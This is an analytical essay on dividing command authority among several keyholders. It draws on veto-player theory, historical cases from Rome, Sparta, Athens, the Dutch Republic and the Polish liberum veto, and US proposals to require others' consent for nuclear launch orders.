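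The results also change if any two of the three holders can approve an order, because nobody then has an individual veto. Starting from 0, the holders at 5 and 9 could together approve any level up to 10. No change could pass against the wishes of the holder at 5, whose veto was redundant under unanimity. More generally, suppose k of n holders must sign, where k is more than half of n. If the holders are numbered from the one who prefers the least force to the one who prefers the most, the frozen levels run from the position of holder n − k + 1 to that of holder k. For holders at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, a 3-of-5 rule freezes only level 5, a 4-of-5 rule freezes levels 2 to 8, and unanimity freezes levels 1 to 9.

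Tsebelis uses the European Union to illustrate how much this can matter. In practice, its governments needed unanimity to pass laws until a treaty that took effect in 1987 introduced voting by large majorities. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

### The advantage of drafting

When several orders could win every signature, the outcome depends on who writes the draft. Starting from 0, the holder at 2 would propose level 2 and get it. The holders at 5 and 9 would each propose a level just under 4, which the holder at 2 would still sign because it is slightly better than 0. Changing the drafter nearly doubles the force, even if the holders and the threshold stay the same. This assumes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the drafter's advantage shrinks if others can amend the draft.

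In American lawmaking, Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it, which is why Tsebelis thinks Congress has more influence over legislation. The president would probably have the advantage over military orders, because the president's staff and commanders have the plans and the intelligence. A legislator or judge who held a share of the command key could refuse a large operation but would struggle to propose a smaller one. Letting any two holders submit a rival draft, and requiring military planners to help them write it, would reduce this imbalance.

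An emergency increases the drafter's power. The holder at 2 could refuse any order above 4 only because doing nothing was tolerable. If an invasion makes doing nothing so bad that this holder would accept anything up to 9, the holder at 9 can draft an order at that level and collect all three signatures. A leader who wants wide powers therefore has a reason to exaggerate a threat, and the other holders need a source of intelligence that the drafter does not control.

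A drafter may also be able to choose a procedure that avoids a reluctant veto player. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, its majority passed the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, a plotter might pass off a deployment in a city as base protection to avoid a reluctant keyholder.

### Vetoes and operations already under way

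In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) takes no position on which institutions are better or whether stability is good. Vetoes preserve good and bad situations alike. He cites a study by Robert Franzese, who found that countries with many veto players tended to maintain their existing pattern of budget deficits. Heavily indebted Italy kept running large deficits, while Switzerland kept its debt and deficits low.

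A rule that requires every keyholder to consent to any change makes a war harder to start, but also harder to end. If the level of force is 7, the holder who prefers 9 can block the other two from lowering it. Even from all-out war at level 10, the three could agree to reduce force only to 8.

An expiry date returns the status quo to 0, and the three can then agree to renew the operation only at levels up to 4. In the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress tried to impose a time limit on military operations. A deadline is less effective when stopping would be dangerous, because an enemy that is still attacking makes 0 a much worse alternative than it was before the war.

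This protection also benefits whoever acts first. If a commander can move the force from 0 to 7 alone under a standing authorization, one sympathetic holder can keep it there. Any authority to begin an operation alone should therefore lapse quickly unless the holders approve the operation.

Holders who cannot agree on changes also lose control over the people who interpret their earlier decisions. Tsebelis makes this argument about courts, which can read a statute as they like as long as lawmakers cannot agree to overrule them. The European Court of Justice issued its most important rulings while governments needed unanimity to legislate. According to a study by Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett that he cites, the court became less active once unanimity was no longer required. Suppose the three holders write a standing authorization that they understand as level 3, and a commander reads it as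 permitting 6. To correct this, they would need the signature of the holder at 9, who prefers the commander's reading. If two holders were enough to suspend an operation, the other two could stop it without that signature.

### Conflicting interests and joint consent

Tsebelis takes the veto players' aims as given. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models officials who might use public office for their own benefit. It treats a constitution as an incomplete contract that gives officials power without specifying everything they may do with it. In the model, elections discipline officials, but not enough. Separating the executive from the legislature helps only if the two have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy. Each then restrains the other to the voters' benefit, and voters learn more about what officials are doing.

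Conflict between the two bodies and a requirement for joint consent are both necessary. If powers are separate but joint consent is not required, each body can take what it wants from the same public funds. Persson and colleagues call this a common-pool problem in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the work. If joint consent is required but the bodies have no conflict, they can collude. A cryptographic key can enforce consent but cannot create conflict, and separate institutions do not guarantee conflict either. Robinson and Torvik argue in *Endogenous Presidentialism* that presidential systems do not necessarily have more checks than parliamentary ones, because presidents have more power over their own coalitions than prime ministers do.

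Buisseret finds that voters can do better when a veto player's survival in office is linked to the proposer's than when the two are separate. Such a link may work well for ordinary policy, where voters can remove both at the next election, but it is a poor safeguard against a coup. A successful plotter need not face that election, and a key holder who would lose office with the president has a strong reason to sign.

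### Why voters sometimes remove checks

Several Latin American electorates have voted to weaken constitutional checks, which is puzzling if those checks restrain officials. In December 1999, 72% of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one legislative chamber and moved powers to President Hugo Chávez. Ecuadorians approved a similar change with 64% of the vote in 2008, and Bolivians did so with 61% in 2009, although Bolivia's president did not get the single chamber he wanted. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) proposes that voters do this because checks make politicians cheaper to bribe.

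In the model, a poor majority elects a president who wants both private gain and money for the poor. Without checks, the president takes a share of the taxes and gives the rest to the poor. A rich elite cannot profitably bribe this president, because the president already has the mix he or she prefers. With checks, the legislature stops the president from taking anything, so even a modest bribe is tempting. An elite organized enough to offer one can buy lower payments to the poor.

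Suppose taxes raise 100 and an unchecked president keeps 20, leaving 80 for the poor. With checks, the poor receive all 100 unless the elite bribes the president. In the harsher version of the model, a bribe leaves the poor with nothing. If the chance of bribery is 10%, the poor can expect 90 on average and should keep the checks. If it is 30%, they can expect 70 and should vote to remove the checks. The break-even chance is 20%, the same as the share an unchecked president would take.

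The evidence for this explanation is mainly case studies. Acemoglu and his co-authors find many complaints in the three countries that an oligarchy controlled the legislature, but acknowledge that the presidents' speeches do not explicitly make the point about bribery. Still, the model implies a risk for divided command. A plotter might be able to bribe holders cheaply if they gain little from their posts, although several of them would have to accept. And if the public came to see the holders as an elite's agents, a leader could campaign on taking their shares away.

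Vetoes that obstruct governments may be especially hard to keep. In a study of 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as strong upper houses, unless these institutions consistently had a political make-up similar to that of the rest of the system. This suggests that governments are most likely to remove the key holders who are most useful, those who often disagree with the executive.

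### Tests of the theory, and orders given in minutes

The evidence on lawmaking is mixed. In a study of labour laws in Western Europe, Tsebelis found that countries passed fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. Angelova and colleagues' *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* examined about 5,600 reform measures and found no support for the theory when it treated all types of government alike. It did find support in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions in which reform needs the agreement of every member party and no one else. There, a greater distance between the most extreme parties significantly reduced reform.

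When command keys operate under a unanimity rule, every holder's signature is necessary and all of them together are sufficient, because the weapons check for the signatures. In an ordinary cabinet, by contrast, a party may be outvoted or may go along with a policy it dislikes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, a review of the field, lists three difficulties for veto-player studies: identifying the veto players, establishing that they are equivalent, and specifying what they want. A key scheme largely removes the first but leaves the other two. A judge who sees only a summary is not equivalent to a general with the full intelligence, and few judges have a known position on how much force to use abroad.

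Most work on veto players concerns legislation. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* describes the presidential veto over bills as one of the best-developed applications of veto models. Tsebelis mentions army officials as possible veto players but leaves them out of his general count because they have a veto only in some countries. He also accepts that a country may need decisiveness in foreign policy and stability elsewhere, and suggests that it can use fewer veto players where it must act quickly.

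An order that holders must approve within minutes differs from a bill in ways that probably help the drafter. Nobody has time to write an amendment, so the draft is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The holders may know little beyond what the drafter tells them. The status quo also changes while they deliberate, whereas an existing law stays in force while legislators debate a bill. Holders may therefore not know what refusing would lead to, which makes the theory's predictions about frozen levels doubtful for a missile attack.

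Standing authorizations are much more like laws than individual orders are, because key holders can read the text, argue over it for weeks and compare it with the one already in force. Holders would mostly be signing authorizations, so the evidence from legislatures is the most relevant. It suggests that holders with very different aims would seldom agree to rewrite an authorization, even one they all thought flawed, if some wanted it broader and others narrower.

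## What happened when past commanders needed each other's consent?

Governments made commanders share decisions long before cryptography could enforce this. Rome had two consuls, Sparta two kings and Athens ten generals. Dutch deputies and Polish nobles could block military decisions without holding command themselves. A consul with a loyal army could sometimes ignore his colleague's veto, which would be harder with weapons that require a second signature. Otherwise, these officeholders faced much the same temptations as command-key holders would.

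### Rome: two consuls, ten tribunes and a dictator

Rome elected two consuls each year with equal power, and either could forbid what the other ordered. This veto was a weaker check than a 2-of-2 threshold, which requires both keyholders to consent, because a consul could act unless his colleague objected. A colleague in another region could hardly object in time.

The Romans usually avoided the problem by giving each consul a separate task and army. Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, reports that each normally took two legions and half the allied troops, and that one consul with such a force decided most wars. In 216 BC, however, Rome sent both consuls with a single army of about 80,000 infantry and 6,000 cavalry to fight the Carthaginian general Hannibal in southern Italy. The consuls, Lucius Aemilius Paullus and Gaius Terentius Varro, commanded on alternate days.

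*Livy on the Battle of Cannae (216bc)* prints Polybius's account beside that of the Roman historian Livy. Polybius says Paullus opposed fighting on flat, treeless ground because Hannibal had the better cavalry. Varro took command the next day and advanced anyway. When Paullus's turn came, the army was too close to the enemy to withdraw safely, so he camped by the river and later declined Hannibal's offer of battle. Varro led the army out on another of his days in command, and Hannibal surrounded and destroyed it near Cannae. Polybius puts the infantry dead at about 70,000, while a summary of Livy's history gives 45,000 dead, including eighty senators.

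Varro and Paullus, the Roman consuls at Cannae, held sole command on alternate days, so neither could veto the other's orders. Varro used his first day to take away most of Paullus's choices for the next day. A command key that passed from one officeholder to another would have the same flaw.

Livy and Polybius may be unfair to Varro. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, is sceptical of Livy's story, in which the common people elect Varro, a lowborn demagogue, and the nobles choose the wise Paullus to restrain him. Livy hints that Varro ordered the battle without telling Paullus. Polybius is more restrained but clearly favours Paullus, whose grandson was his friend. Polybius also reports that the Senate had already decided to fight and had doubled the usual army to do so. If so, the consuls disagreed only about where and when to fight, and Cannae is weaker evidence against shared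 command than its reputation suggests.

The year before, Rome had tried another way of sharing an army. In an emergency the Romans could appoint a dictator, who outranked both consuls for at most six months and had a deputy called the master of the horse. The dictator Fabius avoided battle with Hannibal. After his deputy Minucius won a popular victory over some of Hannibal's foragers, Rome made Minucius his equal, which Polybius calls unprecedented. Fabius offered him a choice between commanding on alternate days and taking half the army. Minucius took half and camped about two kilometres away. Hannibal knew of the rivalry and lured Minucius into an ambush, but Fabius's half of the army rescued him. Minucius then put himself back under Fabius's command.

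Dividing the army exposed half of it to one commander's mistake and left the other half free to help. At Cannae, alternating command exposed nearly the whole army. This is an argument for giving separate keys to separate automated forces, but each commander would then control a force that no colleague could stop, a drawback that mattered less against Hannibal.

Fabius and Minucius gave up their office when the next elections approached. The time limit worked for centuries because dictators respected it. In 82 BC Sulla took the office without a fixed term after winning a civil war, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the law. If automated weapons stopped accepting a dictator's orders when his term ended, he would find it harder to overstay, provided he could not renew the term alone.

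Rome also had ten tribunes, whom the ordinary citizens elected to protect them. Any one of them could veto an act of a magistrate, the Senate or another tribune. Their power ended about a mile outside the city, so they could not halt a general on campaign. Even inside the city, a tribune could lose his veto by being removed from office. In 133 BC Marcus Octavius blocked a land reform by his fellow tribune Tiberius Gracchus. Gracchus got the popular assembly to vote Octavius out of office and then passed the reform. In 49 BC two tribunes used their veto to protect Caesar. The Senate answered with an emergency decree, the tribunes fled to Caesar's camp, and he cited their treatment as a reason to march on Rome.

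### Sparta: two kings in the field

Sparta had two hereditary kings, from different families. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), they could make war on any land they wished, and a Spartan who hindered them risked a curse. Neither formally needed the other's consent. But in about 506 BC the kings Cleomenes and Demaratus led an army of Spartans and allies against Athens, and just before the battle the Corinthians decided they were acting unjustly and went home. Demaratus left too, although he had not quarrelled with Cleomenes before, and the invasion collapsed. He had blocked the campaign by withdrawing, much as the Japanese army later brought down cabinets by refusing to supply a war minister.

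The Spartans responded with a law that only one king could go out with an army. The law prevented another split in front of the enemy by removing the kings' check on each other, at least in the field.

The rivalry between Sparta's two kings, Cleomenes and Demaratus, continued. Some years later Cleomenes went alone to the island of Aegina to arrest supporters of Persia, and the islanders turned him away, objecting in part that the other king was not with him. He then spread a rumour that Demaratus was illegitimate, bribed the oracle at Delphi to confirm it and drove him into exile. *Cleomenes I*, a short biography on the history site Livius, calls the new king, Leotychides, a strawman. With Leotychides as second king, Cleomenes had the consent he needed, and the two went to Aegina together and made the arrests.

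The evidence may not support so coherent a story. Baker (2024) points out that Herodotus tells of Cleomenes in isolated episodes spread over three books, so later readers supplied some of the connections between them. A defeated faction would also have been glad to repeat a charge like the bribery at Delphi.

### Athens: a vote before the battle

In 490 BC ten Athenian generals faced a Persian army at Marathon and could not agree whether to attack, so by default they waited. An eleventh official, the polemarch Callimachus, had an equal vote. Miltiades, one of the generals who wanted to fight, told him that the decision was his, and Callimachus voted to attack. Herodotus does not give the count, but under majority rule Callimachus's vote could have been decisive only if the generals had split five to five.

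These generals also took turns commanding. Herodotus says that those who had voted to fight gave Miltiades their days of command, which he accepted, but he did not attack until his own day came. Herodotus gives no reason for the delay, but perhaps Miltiades wanted to make sure nobody could question his authority.

Athens and Rome rotated command in much the same way, with very different results. At Marathon, the Athenian commanders had voted on whether to fight before the rotation determined who would give the orders. The consuls at Cannae never settled their dispute, and each could pursue his own plan when his turn came. Voting first, as the Athenians did, is closer to a standing authorization, under which one commander acts within limits that a group has approved.

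Herodotus wrote decades after Marathon, and some details may belong to his own time. For example, he says Callimachus was chosen by lot, but the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, dates the use of the lot for such offices to 487 BC, three years after the battle. Historians also disagree about whether the polemarch was still the real commander. Herodotus's report of the vote is probably more reliable than his account of exactly how authority was divided.

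### The Dutch Republic: civilians with a veto

The Dutch Republic gave civilians a share in command. Its States General, an assembly of delegates from seven provinces, sent field deputies with the army to guard the provinces' interests and oversee discipline and supplies. In 1672 William III of Orange took command on the condition that he decide nothing without the deputies, but within a year he was powerful enough to send them home.

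After William died in 1702, the Dutch accepted the Duke of Marlborough as commander of the joint Anglo-Dutch army. He was a foreigner who had never led a large army, and the States General limited his authority in twelve articles. He had to plan operations with the senior Dutch general, and every decision needed the agreement of that general and the deputies. He could give orders to Dutch troops only through their own senior officers.

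*Marlborough and the Field Deputies* (2010), a post on a blog about armies of the period, cites the Dutch historians Olaf van Nimwegen and J. W. Wijn to reject the charge that the deputies prevented a battle in 1702. The claim that they forbade it appears only in the memoirs of the Duke of Berwick, who fought for the French, and Wijn thinks Berwick was misinformed. David Chandler, one of Marlborough's best-known biographers, made the charge, and English-speaking historians long treated the deputies as timid amateurs who kept a genius from winning the war.

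The deputies used their veto in 1703, when Marlborough wanted to attack the fortified lines that protected Brabant. But the Dutch generals had opposed the plan first, and the deputies followed their advice, so the civilians were taking one side in a disagreement among professional soldiers. Van Nimwegen thinks that Marlborough and the Dutch worked together very successfully except in the autumn of 1703 and the second half of 1705.

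Jamel Ostwald, an American historian, defends the Dutch caution. A lost battle near the border could have opened the country to invasion, and at the start nobody knew how good a general Marlborough was. The Dutch preferred to besiege fortresses, which was slower but less risky. Nobody can show that the vetoes prevented a disaster, because the vetoed battles never took place. The deputies also didn't prevent every costly battle. At Malplaquet in 1709 one of them, Sicco van Goslinga, led troops himself, and the Dutch infantry suffered terrible losses.

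The evidence that the deputies were useful in other ways is firmer. During the 450-kilometre march to Blenheim in 1704, the deputy Adolf Hendrik van Rechteren arranged food, fodder, new boots and permission from local rulers to pass. The historian Darryl Dee argues that most deputies had long served on the council that ran Dutch military affairs and often judged better than the generals what the allies could afford. They therefore understood the plans they were refusing. They also spoke for the people who would lose land and money in a defeat.

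### Poland-Lithuania: one deputy against a whole session

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, could pass laws only by unanimous consent. By the later seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session and void every law it had passed by calling out "I do not allow". This right was called the liberum veto, or free veto.

The rule followed from two ideas that each sound reasonable alone. Each deputy carried instructions from a local assembly of nobles, and since all nobles were equal, outvoting one district seemed to violate its rights. The laws of a session were also treated as a single whole, so an objection to one defeated them all. A command system would have the same defect if all five key holders had to sign a month's orders as one document.

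In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to extend a session beyond its legal limit. Histories often call this the first use of the liberum veto, and although he blocked only the extension, it set a precedent. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session before its time had run out, and the session of 1688 collapsed before it had elected a speaker.

In 1660, when the royal court was preparing major constitutional changes, the politician Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro defended the veto, arguing that the right to object let a minority protect the constitution from a reckless majority (Lewandowska-Malec, 2025, *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego*, a Polish review article). An essay in the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna stresses that the veto was much less destructive at first, because the political system could still rally in a crisis.

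The number of failed sessions rose from one reign to the next:

| Reign | Sessions | Passed laws | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan III Sobieski, 1674–96 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Augustus II, 1697–1733 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Augustus III, 1733–63 | 14 | 1 | 13 |

The first row comes from Kołodziej, in *The Legislative Process at the Sejms during the Reign of Jan III*, and the second from Weapons and Warfare, which attributes all ten failures to the veto. That is probably too many, because *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski 2021), a history of the Sejm from 1697 to 1763, records that Augustus II recalled the 1728 session because he was gravely ill and died during the 1733 session. It also names seven successful gatherings under this king rather than eight, and one of those was a general council instead of an ordinary Sejm. The figures for Augustus III come from counting the sessions described in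 *Between Liberty and Crisis*. Only the one in 1736 passed any laws. For 1573 to 1763, the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of 53 failures to the veto.

Opponents could also wait for a session's time to expire, since extending it required everyone's consent. The Sejm of 1713 failed when it could not get that consent, and the Sejm of 1746 dispersed after deputies protested against debating by candlelight. Perłakowski thinks the power to stop proceedings did more harm than the right to object to a law, because it prevented deputies from reading and discussing the bills at all.

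Many objections had little to do with the laws under discussion. In 1702 Kazimierz Pac broke up a session because he had not received a court office. In 1754 the Czartoryski family did so to protect a land deal that the session might have annulled. Stanisław Poniatowski, the deputy who disrupted the 1762 session, became king two years later. Kings also used the veto. *Liberum veto*, an article on the Lithuanian history site LDK istorija, gives John Casimir as an example.

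### Foreign powers and the Polish army

The veto was most dangerous when foreign powers controlled its use. Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* describes Russia, with Prussia's help, as the veto's careful guardian in the eighteenth century, because parliamentary sessions that ended without results passed no reforms. Perłakowski describes how the neighbouring powers' envoys recruited discontented Poles. In the winter of 1719–20, for example, the Russian and Prussian envoys won over the hetmans, the army's chief commanders, who resented recent limits on their powers. A dispute about who should command part of the army then served as the pretext for breaking up the session. Perłakowski mentions no payments, so his evidence is stronger for foreign direction than for bribery, although historians commonly write that the neighbouring powers bribed deputies.

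Foreign powers did not always succeed in breaking up the Sejm. The 1724 session survived after Augustus II reached an agreement with the hetmans, and the 1726 session survived because the Prussian and Russian envoys failed to cooperate. By about 1730 France was also working to disrupt sessions, because it wanted to keep the king's son off the throne. The three rival powers could agree on obstruction even though they wanted different things from Poland. In veto-player theory, a veto is absorbed if it blocks nothing that other vetoes would not already block. The veto of a deputy who acted for a foreign court was almost impossible to absorb, because hardly any Polish interest was close to what that court wanted.

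Partly as a result, the army stayed small. The wartime Sejm of 1703 voted to enlarge it to almost 50,000 men. A settlement in 1717 gave it a permanent budget, which on paper paid for only about 24,000. From 1726 at the latest, successive sessions discussed a larger army. The Sejm of 1736 set up commissions to plan one, but the sessions of 1738, 1740, 1744 and 1748 all ended without approving an increase. Russia had sent 60,000 troops into the country in 1733 to impose Augustus III as king, and Perłakowski suggests that Russian hostility may have been the chief obstacle to reform, followed by domestic opposition. Majority rule might have produced a larger army, or it might have brought the Russian troops back sooner.

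The settlement of 1717 passed even though the king and his armed opponents each had to approve every proposal. They negotiated for months, and a ceremonial session then ratified the result in one day, with so little debate that it became known as the Silent Sejm. The two sides were organized, and both needed an end to the fighting. Under Augustus III, a full chamber of deputies never managed to revise what the settlement had fixed on taxes and the army.

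### The confederation, and what the veto left to the king

Nobles usually got around the veto by forming a confederation, an association for a particular purpose that decided by majority. In 1696 a deputy broke up the Sejm that was preparing a royal election, and a confederation revived it almost at once. Later, whole Sejms met as confederations so that no deputy could use the veto.

A confederated Sejm met in 1764 with Russian troops in the country, and over the next two years majority voting replaced unanimity for most economic and tax matters. Under Russian pressure, the Sejm passed laws in 1768 that preserved the veto for the most important questions. The confederated Sejm that opened in 1788 voted for an army of 100,000, and its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished both the veto and confederations. Two years later, Russia and Prussia forced another confederated Sejm to approve the Second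 Partition, in which they took much of the country. Under majority rule, bribing a single deputy no longer worked, but a foreign army could still intimidate a majority.

The king could also keep governing when the Sejm was blocked. Perłakowski describes how councils of senators took over much of the Sejm's work under both Augustus II and Augustus III, including on the army, diplomacy and finance. They too decided by majority. The king called them when he liked and chose what they discussed. The councils could keep the state running but could not reform it, and their resolutions still legally needed the Sejm's acceptance.

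### Comparing the cases

The Polish case suggests comparing approval rules by how much it would cost to buy the outcome. Suppose five holders would sell their votes for 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 million dollars, and the buyer knows the prices. If k of the n holders must approve an order, the buyer can block it by bribing the cheapest n − k + 1 holders, or get a coup approved by bribing the cheapest k.

| Rule | Cost of blocking an order | Cost of buying approval |
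|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 9 million | 9 million |
| 4-of-5 | 4 million | 17 million |
| 5-of-5 | 1 million | 27 million |

Requiring unanimity makes a coup harder, but it also makes the forces easier to paralyze. An enemy who only wants the machines to stand idle during an invasion would gladly pay one holder for a veto. Adding holders makes this easier, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who would accept a small bribe. If one person in a hundred would sell a veto for almost nothing, and holders act independently, the chance of finding at least one such person is 5% among five holders and 84% among 180, roughly the number of deputies in the Sejm. If blocking an order took two refusals among five holders, the chance of finding enough such people would fall to about 0.1%.

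Two commanders of equal rank avoided paralysis mainly by dividing their tasks, as Roman consuls usually did, or by leaving one at home, as the Spartans chose to do. Both solutions made campaigns easier to run but removed the colleague who could refuse consent. Losing that check matters more for coups than for battles. Sulla and Caesar each marched on Rome with an army that he commanded alone. The Dutch kept the check in the field, where it worked tolerably well when deputies and generals talked every day and shared an enemy. Temporary sole command, such as the Roman dictatorship, also preserved the normal arrangement as long as the holder could be made to leave office.

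Historians have mostly judged these systems by whether they won wars, and have written less about how often they stopped a leader from misusing an army. The Polish veto looks better by the second standard because it constrained kings who wanted more power, although Poland eventually lost its independence.

The cases are also a biased sample. People remember Cannae because so many died there, and Władysław Konopczyński's hostile history of the liberum veto, published in French in 1930, shaped Western opinion of the Sejm for decades. Cooperation attracts less attention. In 207 BC two consuls who disliked each other joined their armies at the river Metaurus and destroyed the reinforcements Hannibal's brother was bringing him. A fair failure rate for shared command would have to count battles like that one, as well as all the years when colleagues agreed and ancient authors saw nothing worth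 recording.

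## Who would share control in proposals for nuclear weapons?

The most detailed arguments about who should hold the keys concern American nuclear weapons, which the president can order used without anyone else's agreement. Since the 1970s, scientists, lawyers and members of Congress have named particular officials who should have to agree first, and have given reasons for each choice. Congress has enacted none of these plans, so they don't show how shared control would work in practice.

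### How an American launch order works

The launch process starts with a conference. If sensors report an incoming attack, the defense secretary and the country's top officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, brief the president on the attack and the possible responses, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark writes in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) that if no attack is under way, the president would talk to the defense secretary, the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and the relevant regional commanders. The president alone decides whether to strike and how.

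A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses a plan or, if time allows, asks Strategic Command to draw up another. The president then calls the Pentagon's war room and reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". Once the duty officer confirms the code, the war room sends an encrypted order to bomber pilots, missile crews and submarines. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, estimate that land-based missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, would leave their silos within minutes.

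The procedure is fast because its designers feared a Soviet surprise attack. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and sending the order take up some of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

The code on the biscuit proves who gave the order, much as a digital signature would, but not that the order is lawful or that the president was sober when giving it. The law of armed conflict allows only attacks that are militarily necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians and do not cause excessive civilian harm. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The code establishes only the authority. Military lawyers help to prepare the war plans, but Gronlund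 and colleagues doubt that anyone in the war room is responsible for assessing whether a particular order is lawful before sending it out. CRS expects that doubts about legality would lead to more consultation and perhaps a revised order, rather than a refusal.

In *The President and the Bomb* (2016), the historian Alex Wellerstein distinguishes the legal power to stop a president's order to use nuclear weapons from the practical ability to do so, and finds little evidence that anyone has either. Crews at the bottom of the chain of command train to carry out a valid order without questioning it. A president could dismiss a defense secretary who refused to pass the order on, and specialists have told Wellerstein that a president might be able to bypass the secretary altogether. He stresses that much of the procedure is secret.

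### Cabinet members, successors, legislators or judges

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed that the secretary of defense certify that a launch order came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it was legal. They worry about officers who obey a rash order, but also about officers who refuse an order they think irrational, which would damage civilian control. If the law required officers to wait for both certificates, they would not have to judge whether an order was rational. The certificates would also guard against a false order sent by a hacker or a deranged aide. But the defense secretary's certificate mostly repeats what the president's code card, known as the biscuit, already proves, so the attorney general would be the only check on a genuine order.

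In *A Three-Person Rule for Nuclear First Use* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon proposes that a president should need the approval of the secretaries of state and defense before using nuclear weapons first. He based the rule on the B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo that American ships forced to the surface with depth charges during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Krepon's account, its three senior officers had agreed to fire only if all of them consented. Two voted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov refused. Krepon wants officials whom the president can reach quickly and who have the confidence of both the president and Congress, which rules out the vice president, whom the Senate does not normally confirm. The submarine is a doubtful precedent for this choice, since a captain does not appoint and dismiss his fellow officers as a president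 does cabinet secretaries.

Jonas and McWhorter (2023), in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, keep the secretary of defense but prefer the vice president to the secretary of state. They want decisions to be fast, secret, expert and accountable to voters, with protection against a rash or impaired president. The vice president is the only other nationally elected official and would inherit the launch codes if the president died. The defense secretary knows the forces and can call on the Pentagon's lawyers. They leave out the attorney general, whom they consider too remote from military matters.

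Gronlund and colleagues would instead require the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Both are elected, and the president cannot dismiss either. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks their whereabouts in case one of them has to take over, so the war room could find them quickly. Each would judge whether the president was fit to give the order and whether the attack was lawful. The president would still choose the attack plan, so the three would not have to negotiate one.

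Other plans give the decision to a larger group in Congress. Stone (1984), in *First Use by Only One Decision Maker*, proposed a committee that could accept or refuse a president's request but could not propose a strike. His organization, the Federation of American Scientists, had drafted a bill in 1975 that listed fourteen posts: the Speaker and the House minority leader, the two Senate party leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each of five committees. A majority would have to approve, and the secretary of state would confirm the vote to the Pentagon. Each party would have held seven seats whoever controlled Congress, so approval would always have needed at least one vote from the president's opponents.

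In Brookings' *Going it alone?* (2016), Michael O'Hanlon suggests requiring approval from a majority of six congressional leaders: the Speaker, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the majority and minority leaders of both houses. He asks only for a majority in case some of them could not be reached in time. This group is less balanced than Stone's, because a party that controlled both houses would have four of the six places, just enough for a majority. As an alternative, O'Hanlon suggests approval by at least two Supreme Court justices. Either group would decide only whether there was a reasonable case that the strike was a last resort and in proportion to the crisis.

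The most restrictive plan is a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who reintroduced it in 2025. It would prohibit a first strike without a declaration of war by Congress, according to the text that the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, published in 2017. The declaration would also have to authorize nuclear use explicitly. Since Congress has not declared a war since the 1940s, Wellerstein regards the bill as in effect a ban on first strikes. (In September 2026 Markey and Lieu also urged President Trump to obtain China's promise to keep humans in control of launches, as IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) reported. That promise would allow a single human to decide.)

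The table covers the case where a president has already decided to strike. It uses the same invented figures as earlier, in which each holder approves 10% of improper orders and 90% of justified ones.

| Proposal | Who must agree with the president | Covers | Improper order approved | Justified order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general | First use | 1% | 19% |
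| Krepon | Secretaries of state and defense | First use | 1% | 19% |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defense secretary | First use | 1% | 19% |
| Gronlund and colleagues | Vice president and Speaker | Any use | 1% | 19% |
| Stone | 8 of 14 legislators | First use | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| O'Hanlon, first option | 4 of 6 legislators | Any use | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| O'Hanlon, second option | 2 of 9 justices | Any use | 23% | Almost 0% |
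| Markey–Lieu bill | Both houses of Congress | First use | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The first four plans have the same arithmetic, so the choice between them depends entirely on who the two officials are. The figures assume that holders decide independently, which is least plausible for two members of the same cabinet. Party loyalty would also make the two groups of legislators less reliable than calculated.

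The rule for justices is surprisingly weak. If the president may ask all nine and needs only two to agree, an improper order is more likely to succeed than if the president had to persuade one particular justice. Naming two justices in advance would reduce the chance of success from 23% to 1%.

### Why most proposals cover only first use

First use means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them, and second use means using them in response to a nuclear attack. Most of the proposals leave second use to the president alone because of the ten-minute limit. Stone also saw a constitutional difference between repelling an attack and turning a conventional war into a nuclear one. He thought a president facing defeat in a conventional war had time to consult, since no such war is lost in minutes. He quoted a deputy secretary of state's 1973 testimony that American nuclear forces in Europe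 were very unlikely to be overrun within two days.

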